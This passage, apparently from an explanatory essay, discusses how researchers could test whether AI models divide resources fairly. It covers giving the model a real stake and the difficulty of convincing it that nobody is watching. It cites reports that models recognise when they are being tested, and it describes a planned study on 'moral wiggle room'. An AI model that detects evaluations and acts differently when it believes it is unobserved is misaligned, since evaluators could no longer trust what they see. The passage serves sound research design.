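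The model would also need a real stake, meaning something it already pursues in other settings. Developers train many models to complete tasks, so the prize might be extra computing time that makes success more likely. Another system would get whatever the model doesn't take. Researchers could check that the prize matters by seeing whether the model takes it when nobody else is affected. They should also ask the model what a fair division would be, without first telling it what most people think.

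The hardest requirement to meet is that the model believes nobody is watching. A message promising privacy is what a tester would write, and in 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that models can come to recognise when they are being tested. A model that obeyed the coin in "private" might be fair or might have spotted the test, and one that ignored the coin might be unfair or might have concluded that the other system didn't exist. Researchers could vary the signs of observation and compare the results, but a model that treated every version as a test would behave the same way in all of them, whatever its motives.

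The closest planned experiment is Hua (2026), *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image*, which concerns "moral wiggle room", the freedom to act selfishly while avoiding knowledge of the harm. The model chooses how to allocate payoffs and can first find out, at no cost, what another party would get. Some people prefer not to find out, and Hua wants to learn whether this depends on having a self-image to protect, which a model presumably lacks. The plan is for 40 to 80 runs per condition, and the registry still listed the study as in development in April 2026.

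Either result will be hard to interpret. A model that doesn't look may be imitating the many people who have written about preferring not to know. A model that does look may have learned in training to gather information before it answers, regardless of how it uses that information.
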